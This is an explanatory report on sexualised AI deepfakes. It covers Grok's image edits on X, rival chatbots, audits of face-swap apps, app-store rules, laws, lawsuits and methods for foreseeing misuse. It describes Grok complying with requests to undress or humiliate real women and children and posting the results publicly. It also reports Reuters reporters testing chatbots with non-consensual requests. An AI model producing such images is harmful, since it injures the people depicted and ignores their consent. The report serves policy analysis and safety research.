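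Sampling error explains almost none of the gap. The 95% margin of error for CCDH's 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images out of three million. Sampling error matters much more for the estimate of images of children, which is based on only 101 pictures. The standard error of such a small count is roughly its square root, here about 10, so a range of two standard errors either way is 81 to 121. Each sampled picture represents about 231 images (4.62 million ÷ 20,000), so the estimate ranges from about 19,000 to 28,000.

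That range accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes about who was under 18. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH counted sexualised images under its own definition, which may not match some countries' laws.

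None of the three counts measured consent. CCDH warned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts, according to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. A picture like Musk's of himself in a bikini would therefore count, and so would an edit of a photograph that was already sexual. The totals also count images rather than people, and one woman may appear in dozens. They are good evidence that the account produced sexualised pictures on an enormous scale, but they do not give the number of SNCII images or victims.

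The counts also left out what people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. In January, *WIRED* reported that AI Forensics had recovered about 800 of these items, and that almost 10% appeared to show very young people in sexual acts. The items were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an overall rate. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. If AI Forensics judged the ages correctly, the recovered material shows that such images existed. The counts can't be used to disprove his claim because they include images of people in swimwear.

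Most of the people in the pictures on X were apparently not famous. An AI model recognised public figures in only 6% of Bouchaud's images, although it would have missed minor celebrities.

### Humiliation without nudity

Users also asked for edits that were cruel in other ways. Under the same teenager's post, strangers asked @Grok to show her as a caricature of a person with Down syndrome and to put her in an SS uniform, and it posted both images. The Guardian reported that people had used Grok to add blood, bruises and forced smiles to photographs of women.

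Two lawsuits describe attacks on women's religious identity. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who is Jewish and has a child with Musk, alleges that Grok produced a picture of her in a bikini covered in swastikas. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, alleges in a November 2026 suit that Grok edited her picture to remove her hijab and add slurs.

A nudity filter would miss the removal of a hijab because the result is an ordinary picture of a woman with uncovered hair. Detecting the problem requires knowing how she dresses or comparing the edit with the original. Developers could block edits that remove any clothing from a photograph of a real person, but this would also stop someone from removing a hat from his own photo.

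Lawmakers have had similar trouble deciding which images the law should cover. In spring 2026, Canadian MPs extended a bill on sexual deepfakes to "nearly nude" images but voted down a proposal to include other humiliating images, such as pictures of people covered in blood or bruises.

### What xAI knew beforehand

xAI had almost eight months' notice of this exact misuse from the report in 404 Media. Reuters later reported that in August 2025 a group of watchdog organisations, including The Midas Project, wrote to warn that the company was one small step from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". On 19 September the European Commission sent X questions about Grok. IT-Online says these covered the antisemitic posts Grok's account had produced that summer, but it is unclear whether they also covered undressing.

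The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that X's own safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. Vergnolle cites the newspaper's finding, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate.

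xAI had also identified the danger in writing. Its privacy assessment said that someone could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But the company rated the occasional creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk because of its safeguards. These included limits on people who had not logged in, so that a wrongdoer would probably need an account that xAI could ban. That is a reasonable defence against a few determined blackmailers. It works much less well against thousands of logged-in users who each make two or three pictures in public.

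The assessment did not cover the @Grok account separately. xAI told the Canadian investigators that a separate assessment was unnecessary because the account was only another way to reach existing functions. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because pictures from the website stay private unless the user shares them, while the account's replies are visible to everyone who can see the thread. X Corp. had assessed an earlier image model but did not add Grok Imagine to its assessment until March 2026. In three annual reports to the EU on its platform's risks, X never assessed Grok.

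xAI and X Corp. told the Canadian office that they had never intended to generate sexualised deepfakes, and that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they make. When journalists asked xAI for comment, they got an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

### What rival editors did

After xAI announced its restrictions in January, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another wearing clothes and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second later that month. Other companies had already limited similar requests, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same ones.

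The comparison makes Grok's rivals look slightly safer than they were, because a request is easy to refuse when the user states that the person pictured hasn't consented. In December 2025, *WIRED* found that simply worded requests could get Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. Unlike Grok, however, neither chatbot posted its pictures beneath the victim's own post.

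### The restrictions

From 8 January, or 9 January by some accounts, only paying users could edit images through the @Grok account. The Verge pointed out that anyone could still make the edits for free with the button on X or in Grok's own app. By then, Britain's prime minister and others had condemned the pictures, and the restriction would also have earned xAI money from users who subscribed to keep editing.

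On 14 January X announced that users, including subscribers, could no longer use the account to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website continued to make sexual content. xAI told the Canadian investigators that it had extended its block on sexualised deepfakes to the app and website on 14 January. The Reuters tests suggest that the block often failed.

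X was also slow to remove existing pictures. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that even after X took down a post, its image stayed on X's servers, and anyone who had saved the image's address could still open it.

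In March xAI limited the Imagine section of its app and website to subscribers. It later told the Canadian office that it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothes. X Corp. said in the same month that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but did not say how many there had been. xAI could not say how many sexualised deepfakes its app and website had produced, because it had no reliable way to count them.

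In June 2026, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that a *WIRED* investigation had found explicit AI-made content still available on Grok's own site.

### What regulators have done

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines within a week. All three restored access by 1 February, the last two after the companies had promised or introduced further safeguards. The blocks ended before anyone had published evidence that the new safeguards worked.

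California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January. Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. Such a letter states the attorney general's view of the law, which a company can contest in court.

Canada has reached the clearest conclusion, with its privacy commissioner finding on 11 June that both companies had broken federal privacy law. They had used people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies argued that the user who types the request is the one using the information. The commissioner replied that the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it as a business. Under the law, a fake picture of an identifiable woman is information about her, even though the body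 is invented.

The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could prove their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but accepted his other recommendations, including a yearly audit by an outside firm, and promised quarterly reports. His office considers the complaint unresolved. It can't fine the companies or order them to comply, and Dufresne used the case to ask for both powers.

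Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January and has not yet decided whether X broke the law. It can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that the law restricts action against standalone chatbots. The investigation therefore covers Grok's public replies on X, but much of the private image-making may be out of reach.

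On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. It had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and X fixed this. Ofcom said the fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, so the fix is not evidence that the undressing problem has been solved.

The EU's case is more directly about foresight. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for serious risks in their own services and reduce them. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* that it would examine whether X had done so for Grok, and whether it had submitted a risk report before adding functions that could seriously change the platform's risks. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission saw no need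 for immediate measures because X had been adjusting its filters.

The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X's risk reports should have covered it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave a new AI feature out of its risk reports by having a sister company run it. The EU's new ban on undressing tools, which took effect the same week, does not settle that question.

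### The victims' own suits

St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January, after reporting that users had made sexualised fakes from her photographs, including one taken when she was a child. In March three Tennessee teenagers sued in California, alleging that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse material without their knowledge. Another class action also names Stability AI.

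In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in June for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. According to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, users made sexual fakes of her after she criticised Musk and Grok. One was a video in which someone appears to drug her with chloroform to assault her. She wants the court to make xAI adopt lasting technical measures that stop Grok from producing such images of her without her consent.

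Asato's lawyers say that Grok's internal instructions forbid helping with crime but place no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. They argue that xAI chose this behaviour and should be held responsible for it. The instructions, as described, concern fiction, so the court may have to decide whether xAI should have expected Grok to apply them to a real woman's photograph. The lawyers call the case the first to use privacy law directly against an AI developer. A ruling for Asato could expose other makers of image models to similar claims.

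## Face-swap apps, app stores and laws aimed at tools, 2024 to 2026

xAI runs Grok itself, so it could change the chatbot for every user at once. No single company has that power over the hundreds of small picture editors in Apple's and Google's app stores. Many of them swap faces. A user can put a friend's face on a film star's body as a joke, or a classmate's face on a naked one.

### The audit of face-swap apps

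In May 2026, Daffalla and colleagues published a systematic test of such apps. The test assumes an attacker who uses only the app's interface and doesn't try to trick a filter, so it shows whether an app has a working safeguard but not how hard that safeguard would be to bypass.

A search for "face swap" in the two stores found 420 apps, but the researchers excluded 265. Of those, 82 had no face swap at all, 50 offered only the developer's own pictures as bodies, and 33 worked only on videos, live camera images or group photographs. Another 81 had disappeared from the store or did not work, and 19 were not in English or were too old for the test phones.

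The remaining 155 apps could put any face on any body. The researchers tried each app with four pairs of AI-made pictures, one pair each for a man and a woman with lighter skin and a man and a woman with darker skin. Each pair had one picture of a clothed person and one of a nude body. If an app gave only a vague error message, they tried again with clothed pictures and counted the first attempt as blocked only if the second one worked.

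| Result | Apple's store | Google's store | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four nude swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Blocked some of them | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

The difference between the stores is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy may explain it, because Google required AI apps to block prohibited content and Apple had no specific rule. But most of the apps in Google's store failed too, so the rule evidently did not ensure that developers added a filter.

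None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned undressing people or making nude pictures. They mostly advertised the apps as fun, and 45 suggested swapping faces with friends, family or other people the user knew. The terms of service were no better as a guide, since users had to get the consent of the people pictured under the terms of 25% of the apps that allowed every nude swap and 23% of those that blocked every one. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones, so users could only find out whether an app had a filter by trying it.

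The 70% figure covers only apps that accept two pictures of the user's choice. The 109 unsafe apps were 26% of everything the search returned. But the researchers used a single search term and left out video swaps, so they probably undercounted the unsafe apps in the stores. Some filters may also treat AI-made nudes differently from real photographs. The test measured what the apps allow, not how many customers use them to make SNCII.

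### Banning a name or a function

A store that identified undressing apps by their descriptions would have missed all 109 apps. Google's rules already covered apps that claim to undress people, "even if labeled as prank or entertainment apps", as quoted in *Broken Promises*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, which monitors large technology companies. But such a rule has little effect on developers who make no such claim.

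Developers can also describe an app one way in an app store and another way in ads. Context, a news site, found four apps that looked like harmless photo editors in Apple's store, while their makers advertised them on Facebook and Instagram as tools for removing women's clothes from photos. Someone reviewing only the store pages would not have seen those ads.

In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both app stores for words commonly used to promote undressing apps and found many such apps. It repeated the searches in June and found none. The stores had apparently acted against apps that used those words, but many other tools that did the same thing remained.

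Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), published on 19 October, describes a test with four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two of which had parental controls. The investigators entered 14 search terms and tried the first 15 apps for each, using AI-made pictures of women. Both stores blocked the most obvious terms, but ordinary ones such as "AI photo editor" still led to nudify apps. The accounts could access 135 apps that the group classed as nudify. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the count included apps that could add bikinis or lingerie, so not all 135 necessarily produced nudity.

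Parental controls did not solve the problem, because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. Removing an app from the store also did not disable copies already installed on the test phones.

Two weeks later, *WIRED* reported on developers who were deliberately hiding the function. According to Gangwar's summary in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026), researchers had found a network of more than 400 apps and websites. The apps looked innocent in the stores but revealed a deepfake tool once installed. The researchers traced them to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

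Those developers knew what they were selling, but many of the developers in the face-swap audit may never have added a filter. The two problems need different checks. A reviewer can find a missing filter by uploading one nude test picture before approving the app, but has to test the app again later, as a customer would, to find a hidden tool.

Apple changed its rules in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. It banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against hidden features. Apple said it already removed developers who added such tools after review, a practice it called a "bait-and-switch". Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related searches. Apple's new wording concerns what an app produces, so it could cover a face-swap app with no nudity filter. In practice, that depends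 on whether Apple's reviewers test the app with a nude picture.

### What the $3.9 billion figure includes

According to the Tech Transparency Project, the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue worldwide. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) describes the $3.9 billion as money that Apple and Google made from apps "such as Grok". Sherman is a campaign director at UltraViolet, a women's advocacy group that wants state attorneys general to act against the stores.

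The $3.9 billion is the apps' revenue, so the first part of that description is wrong. The stores keep only a commission, usually 15% to 30%.

The part about Grok is plausible, since the investigators would have counted it if it appeared among the first 15 results and undressed the woman in the test picture. The total also covers all of an app's revenue, including payments from people who only wanted to brighten holiday photos.

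Earlier counts suggest that big general apps account for most of the money. In April, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reported 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue for a group of apps that Gangwar puts at about 38. That is around $3 million per app, compared with $29 million in October. Total reported revenue was 32 times higher after six months, far too much for ordinary growth, and October's 5.5 billion downloads would be about two for every three people on Earth. The October figures therefore almost certainly include general apps, whether or not Grok is one of them.

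That figure should not be used as an estimate of what people spend on nudifiers. In July 2025, Indicator estimated that the nudifier economy might be worth up to $36 million a year. That estimate is also rough and covers one year instead of an app's whole life, but it is meant to measure the nudifier trade itself.

### What a required nudity filter would cost

Daffalla and colleagues recommend that app stores ban AI image apps that lack safeguards against nudity. These safeguards are usually classifiers that detect nudity, which most developers could conveniently run on a server. Among the apps whose privacy policies mentioned face data, 81 processed it on a company's servers and only 17 on the user's phone.

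Any filter will also block some innocent pictures. Suppose an app handles a million swaps a day and 5,000 of them use a nude body. A filter that catches 95% of the nude pictures and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 4,750 nude swaps and 9,950 harmless ones, such as beach photographs. About two thirds of the blocked pictures would be innocent. But a user whose beach picture is blocked can choose another, while each of the 250 nude swaps the filter misses could harm a real person.

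The filters may also fail more often for people with darker skin. Of the 16 apps that blocked only some swaps, eight failed only on people with darker skin, three only on people with lighter skin, and five on both. This is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time. The researchers also had only one pair of pictures for each combination of sex and skin tone, so differences in pose or lighting could have affected the results. But they cite earlier work that found similar problems in nudity detection. A store that required filters would need to test them on many skin tones, or the rule would protect some people less than others. The audit did not measure how often the filters blocked ordinary pictures.

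A filter would also stop adults who make sexual pictures of themselves or of performers who have agreed. A developer who wants these customers could verify consent instead. A face swap would need more than one check, because every deepfake involves at least two people, as 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* points out. The person whose body is shown may have agreed only to pose for one photograph. Daffalla and colleagues suggest warning messages for apps meant for adult content, but in their test some apps displayed a warning and then completed the swap anyway.

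App store rules can't stop someone from running a model at home. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes people on 4chan who follow guides, download open-weight models and make the pictures on their own computers, where neither a platform nor a payment company can stop them. Some users of a blocked app would presumably learn to do the same, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate during the lunch break may not have the time or skill. The strongest argument for a filter is that it would stop the attacker the audit modelled, even if it didn't stop more skilled ones.

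### Search results, ads and bots

People also reach undressing websites without an app store. In its 2025 study, the institute examined 31 sites with a combined 21 million visits a month. 404 Media reports that searches for common terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing all produced at least one such tool in the first 20 results, and that on Bing one was the first result every time.

In its 2026 study, the institute found links to the tools on the first page of results on all three search engines. Many of the links were in articles ranking the "best" tools, and some of those articles were on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. When the institute asked six AI chatbots for a list of undressing apps, all six, including Grok, refused.

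The ten busiest sites in the 2026 study had about 54 million visits a month, more than twice the total for all 31 sites in 2025. The trade probably grew, but the 2026 list also included general editing sites, which may explain part of the increase.

Mentions of the tools online are a better measure of how heavily sellers advertise than of how many customers they get. In the 2025 study, X accounted for 71% of 410,592 mentions on social media and other sites over five years. But in the 2026 study, X supplied only 1.3 million of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites, or 0.8%. Many of the accounts posting about the tools on X appeared to be automated, which helps explain the gap. In one campaign, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times.

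Display ads brought the ten sites 4.4 million visits, about a ninth as many as unpaid search results. By this measure, search engines could do more than advertising networks to make the sites harder to find. But ads may matter more than this if they bring in customers who later return on their own.

Meta prohibits ads for undressing tools, but the institute found that advertisers had posted identical ads for one tool more than 600 times on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Meta removed some of them, but others seem to have run for months. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (September 2026) reported that the Tech Transparency Project had found 332 ads containing child sexual abuse material that Meta had failed to detect that year. Many of the ads promoted undressing apps, and some used photographs of real children.

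### Which part of the chain each law reaches

Making and spreading a fake picture takes several steps, and each law covers only some of them. A developer trains a model, a company builds an app around it, and a store, search engine or advertiser brings in customers. A customer then makes the picture, and somebody posts it.

| Law | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing, threatening to publish, and removal by platforms | Crimes in force since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
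| Minnesota's ban | Undressing apps | Passed in April 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Sharing or threatening to share, and the duties of social networks and search engines | In force, with some extra duties for the largest services phased in later |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Creating a fake or asking someone to create it | These offences in force since 6 February 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | Supplying undressing tools, and removal within 48 hours | Became law on 29 April 2026, with provisions starting on separate dates |
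| EU ban under the AI Act | Undressing tools | In effect since early December 2026 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, but not to make a fake and keep it. An AI-made image counts only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one and it shows nudity or sexual conduct, so most of Grok's bikini pictures would fall outside the law. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

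Daffalla and colleagues conclude that the removal duty probably does not apply to the app stores or to the face-swap apps they tested, because neither hosts pictures that users share. The stores also have protection under Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for content other people provide.

Minnesota was the first American state to ban the apps themselves. Daffalla and colleagues expect its law to become a test case, because sexual pictures made with everyone's consent are generally legal and the First Amendment may protect software that makes them. A law requiring a filter could face the same objection. A California law in force since January 2026 instead allows civil suits against companies that knowingly help deepfake pornography services operate.

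Britain now has offences covering most steps from supplying the tool to sharing the result, with the supply offence the newest. Parts of an act can take effect some time after royal assent. Parliament passed the offences of creating and requesting fakes in 2025, but they did not take effect until February 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identifies app stores as the main gap. Social networks and search engines must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, but app stores do not have the same duties. The institute wants the government to extend the Online Safety Act to app stores.

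The EU ban could be the broadest. Daffalla and colleagues, writing in May about the provisional text, say it covered both apps sold for undressing and general image tools without safeguards against SNCII. On that reading, a company offering one of the 109 unsafe apps in Europe would now have to add a filter or withdraw the app. Under a law that covers only "undressing tools", a court would have to decide whether an ordinary face-swap app is one.

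Only three of the 70 Android apps in the audit came from developers in the United States, while others came from India, China, Vietnam and elsewhere. A regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a tiny company abroad, but would find it easier to collect one from Apple or Google.

### Suits and threats against distributors

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, took that approach on 16 July 2026, when he sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters demanding that they remove eight apps from Apple's store and five from Google's (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Two days later, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reported that Apple had removed several. The letters got a quick response without a court ruling, but they concerned 13 listings, and three months later the Tech Transparency Project found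 135 apps.

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI undressing apps, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta said the company had repeatedly got around its ad reviews. Such a suit can raise costs for one persistent seller, but it does not improve the reviews, and the ads that Ars Technica described appeared the following year.

State and territorial attorneys general have also pressured companies. Sherman writes that 47 of them sent letters to technology and financial companies in August 2025. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, xAI's parent company, over Grok's sexualised images.

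### Is an unsafe design a defect?

American product liability law can hold a manufacturer responsible for a dangerous design even if the product works as intended. In many states, the injured person has to show that the maker could have foreseen the danger and that a reasonable, safer design would have reduced it. A table saw without a blade guard is a classic example. The maker cannot escape liability just by blaming a careless user, because some carelessness is foreseeable.

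For a face-swap app, the argument is that the missing guard is a nudity filter. In the audit, 30 apps blocked all four nude swaps, which supports the argument by showing that a safer design was possible. Someone suing xAI could similarly point to the rival chatbots that refused the requests Grok accepted.

The argument would work differently against xAI and Stability AI, the two companies named in the class action mentioned earlier. xAI ran Grok on its own servers and could change it after the first complaints. Stability gave its model away, and anyone could remove the filter. A claimant might say that Stability should have kept sexual images out of the original training data, as it later did for version 2.0. Stability could reply that other people can add the missing material by fine-tuning, so the safer design would not have prevented the harm. The claimant would also have to show which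 model produced the picture, which may be impossible if it came from a website that does not name its software.

Defendants can also argue that software is not legally a product, a point on which courts disagree, or that the person who made the picture is to blame. They can invoke the First Amendment or Section 230 as well.

Section 230 is a weaker defence when the claim concerns a company's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The court reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a product, not as the publisher of someone else's message. Section 230 also protects a company only from liability for information that somebody else provides, and xAI may count as one of the creators of a picture that Grok generates from a user's prompt.

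Daffalla and colleagues rely on a different case, in which a website for finding roommates lost its immunity because it required users to state preferences about matters such as sex and sexual orientation, which broke housing law. They argue that an image app could lose protection too if it has no safeguards and its design or marketing encourages SNCII. One app they tested told users to put their face wherever their imagination dared and added, "we won't judge". The comparison is less convincing for an app that only lacks a filter, because the roommate site made users answer the unlawful questions, whereas a face-swap app only lets them upload a nude picture.

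Unlike the app's developer, the stores neither build the tool nor process the photograph, so a claimant would need to show that they did more than list the app. The claimant might cite the Tech Transparency Project's report that both stores showed ads for nudify apps to the imaginary 13-year-old.

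## Methods for foreseeing misuse before release, 2018 to 2026

A product liability claim can depend on what the maker could have foreseen. In 2018, Freed and colleagues called for safety reviews during design, and researchers and companies have since tried several other ways of predicting misuse. Most of these methods produce longer lists of possible harms, but there is much less evidence that the lists lead to safer products.

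### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

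Outside researchers used the nine months to test the model. Two researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge fake news articles picked from GPT-2's better outputs. People found articles from the second version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, close to the score for real New York Times articles. A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up the ideology of each fairly quickly.

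OpenAI also monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2, including a few explicit plans, but no clear case of actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement and thought the people involved knew little about machine learning. They could not see what governments or private groups were doing.

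People later misused other models in ways OpenAI had feared. Yannic Kilcher's bots automated abusive posts in 2022, and James Florence's chatbots impersonated a woman in 2023. So the forecast was roughly right about what people would do, but nine months was too short to test it. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may have been too weak and awkward to be worth misusing. Forum monitoring can't show which explanation is right.

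The effect of a staged release also depends on what other people do in the meantime. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI had finished releasing its own, partly to show that they could. Another student, in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. By November OpenAI had concluded that secrecy would not stop anyone motivated enough to build their own.

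Solaiman and colleagues pointed to deepfake apps and warned that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse language models too, although they could not say when. This was the most accurate forecast in their report. Undressing websites and Grok's edit button later let unskilled people misuse image models.

In a staged release, the company normally decides who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes giving that choice to a neutral board, because testers may keep quiet about bad results if they think the company will end their access.

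### Trying to hurt someone with the product

A few weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a talk called *Abusability Testing* (2019) at a security conference. By "abusability" he meant the potential for users to exploit a technology to harm others, according to a news report carried by MacSurfer. He wanted companies to take this as seriously as security. Companies already pay people to try to break into their systems. An abusability tester would instead log in as an ordinary customer and try to use the product to harm someone else.

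In 2021, Slack, a workplace chat service, launched a feature that let anyone with a person's email address send them an invitation with a message attached. Marketplace's *How to imagine the worst possible use of your product* (2021) reported that people immediately saw that the message could be abusive, and that Slack promptly removed the option to write one. Slack gave up very little, because the invitations still worked without messages. A tester with two accounts could have found the problem in minutes before release.

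Several guides describe how to organise this kind of work. IBM published one on "coercive control resistant design" in 2020, according to The Next Web (2021). List Apart's *Design for Safety* recommends starting with research into how people might use the product as a weapon, and into the experiences of survivors and perpetrators. A tester who has read about real abusers is more likely to think of checking a delivery notification or a shared calendar than one who hasn't.

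### Threat models that start from a partner or a classmate

Security engineers use threat modelling to work out who might attack a system and how. In *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, Slupska and Tanczer (2021) apply it to abusive partners, using four questions from the security writer Adam Shostack: what are you building, what can go wrong, what should you do about it, and did you do a decent job?

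For the second question, they list five common threats:

- using ownership of a device or account to control someone
- getting into the victim's own device or account
- sending harmful messages
- exposing private information
- "gaslighting", such as changing the heating remotely to make someone doubt their sanity

They then work through a hypothetical smart lock that people open with a phone. It has two kinds of account. An Owner can read the log of who opened the door and remove other users, while a Guest can only lock and unlock it. An abusive Owner would need no technical skill to shut his partner out, learn exactly when she leaves and comes home, or unlock the door just before she arrives so that she thinks she forgot to lock it.

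Slupska and Tanczer suggest 19 changes to a hypothetical lock. The maker could give all residents equal rights, require everyone's consent to important changes, prevent anyone from altering the log, and alert the other users whenever someone reads it. But an abuser would then learn that his partner had been checking on him, and Slupska and Tanczer warn that even removing an abuser's account can provoke violence. The exercise shows how to find problems, but with no real lock to test, it doesn't show whether survivors would be safer with the redesigned version.

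The method needs some adjustment for image and voice tools. A classmate who misuses one to impress friends usually has a yearbook photograph of the target but no shared account, and little time, so the first two threats matter less than messages and exposure. The list also needs an entry for making false pictures or recordings of someone, because "exposure" does not cover a fake nude, which reveals nothing that existed.

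*Threat Me Right* (2025), by Turk, Talas and Hutchings, argues that existing tools often miss people who hurt someone by using technology as intended. It proposes HARMS, a model meant to cover more relationships than earlier ones. Its categories are harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. In *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, Hutchings adds that designers should treat abuse as something any user might do, not as the work of a separate class of abusers.

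### Impact statements and the people who fill them in

Some of the main AI conferences began asking researchers to describe the wider effects of their work. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that these statements broadened discussion of how machine learning could affect society, but tended to focus on the benefits. The DeepFaceLab paper's broader impact passage, which left out harassment, fits that pattern.

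Companies write similar documents for their products, but they can identify a danger and do little about it. xAI's privacy assessment mentioned sexual exploitation and rated the risk as low. In a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment needs a forum with the power to make developers change the system. Otherwise the people who want to release the product also decide whether its risks are acceptable.

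The people who fill in the forms may not care about them either. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce such reviews ("RAI" means responsible AI). One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness. Another team filled in its templates purely to show clients that it had complied, and did so after the work was done, when the answers could no longer change the design. The study covered only one organisation.

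Nahar and colleagues tried to get practitioners' attention with short, vivid stories that a language model wrote about their products. In one, a maintenance system learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing repairs until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

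This large effect suggests that motivation matters as much as the form. But a dramatic story may draw attention away from duller harms that happen more often. A developer who has just read about a trapped employee may not think of a pupil editing a classmate's photograph, even though that needs no unusual chain of events.

### Tools that suggest harms

Other researchers have built software to help developers think of possible harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that uses a grid with a row for each group of people a system might affect and a column for each way it might go wrong. For a hiring system, one square might be an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects. The tool turns each square into an unfinished story, which crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 complete.

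The tool produced 4,113 answers across five imaginary systems, and the researchers judged only 7% of them meaningless. The crowd and GPT-3 together produced a wider range of harms than either did alone. However, the tool produced more than 800 answers per system, and the specialists who reviewed the results worried that it replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reading them.

*AHA!* also has a more basic limitation for predicting harassment. Its columns list mistakes, such as false positives, but a nudify service hurts people when it works correctly. In early trials, when a story left unclear how people would use the system, both the crowd and GPT-3 tended to describe bad uses. Buçinca and colleagues wanted descriptions of consequences, so they made the uses explicit. A team worried about misuse should probably leave the uses open.

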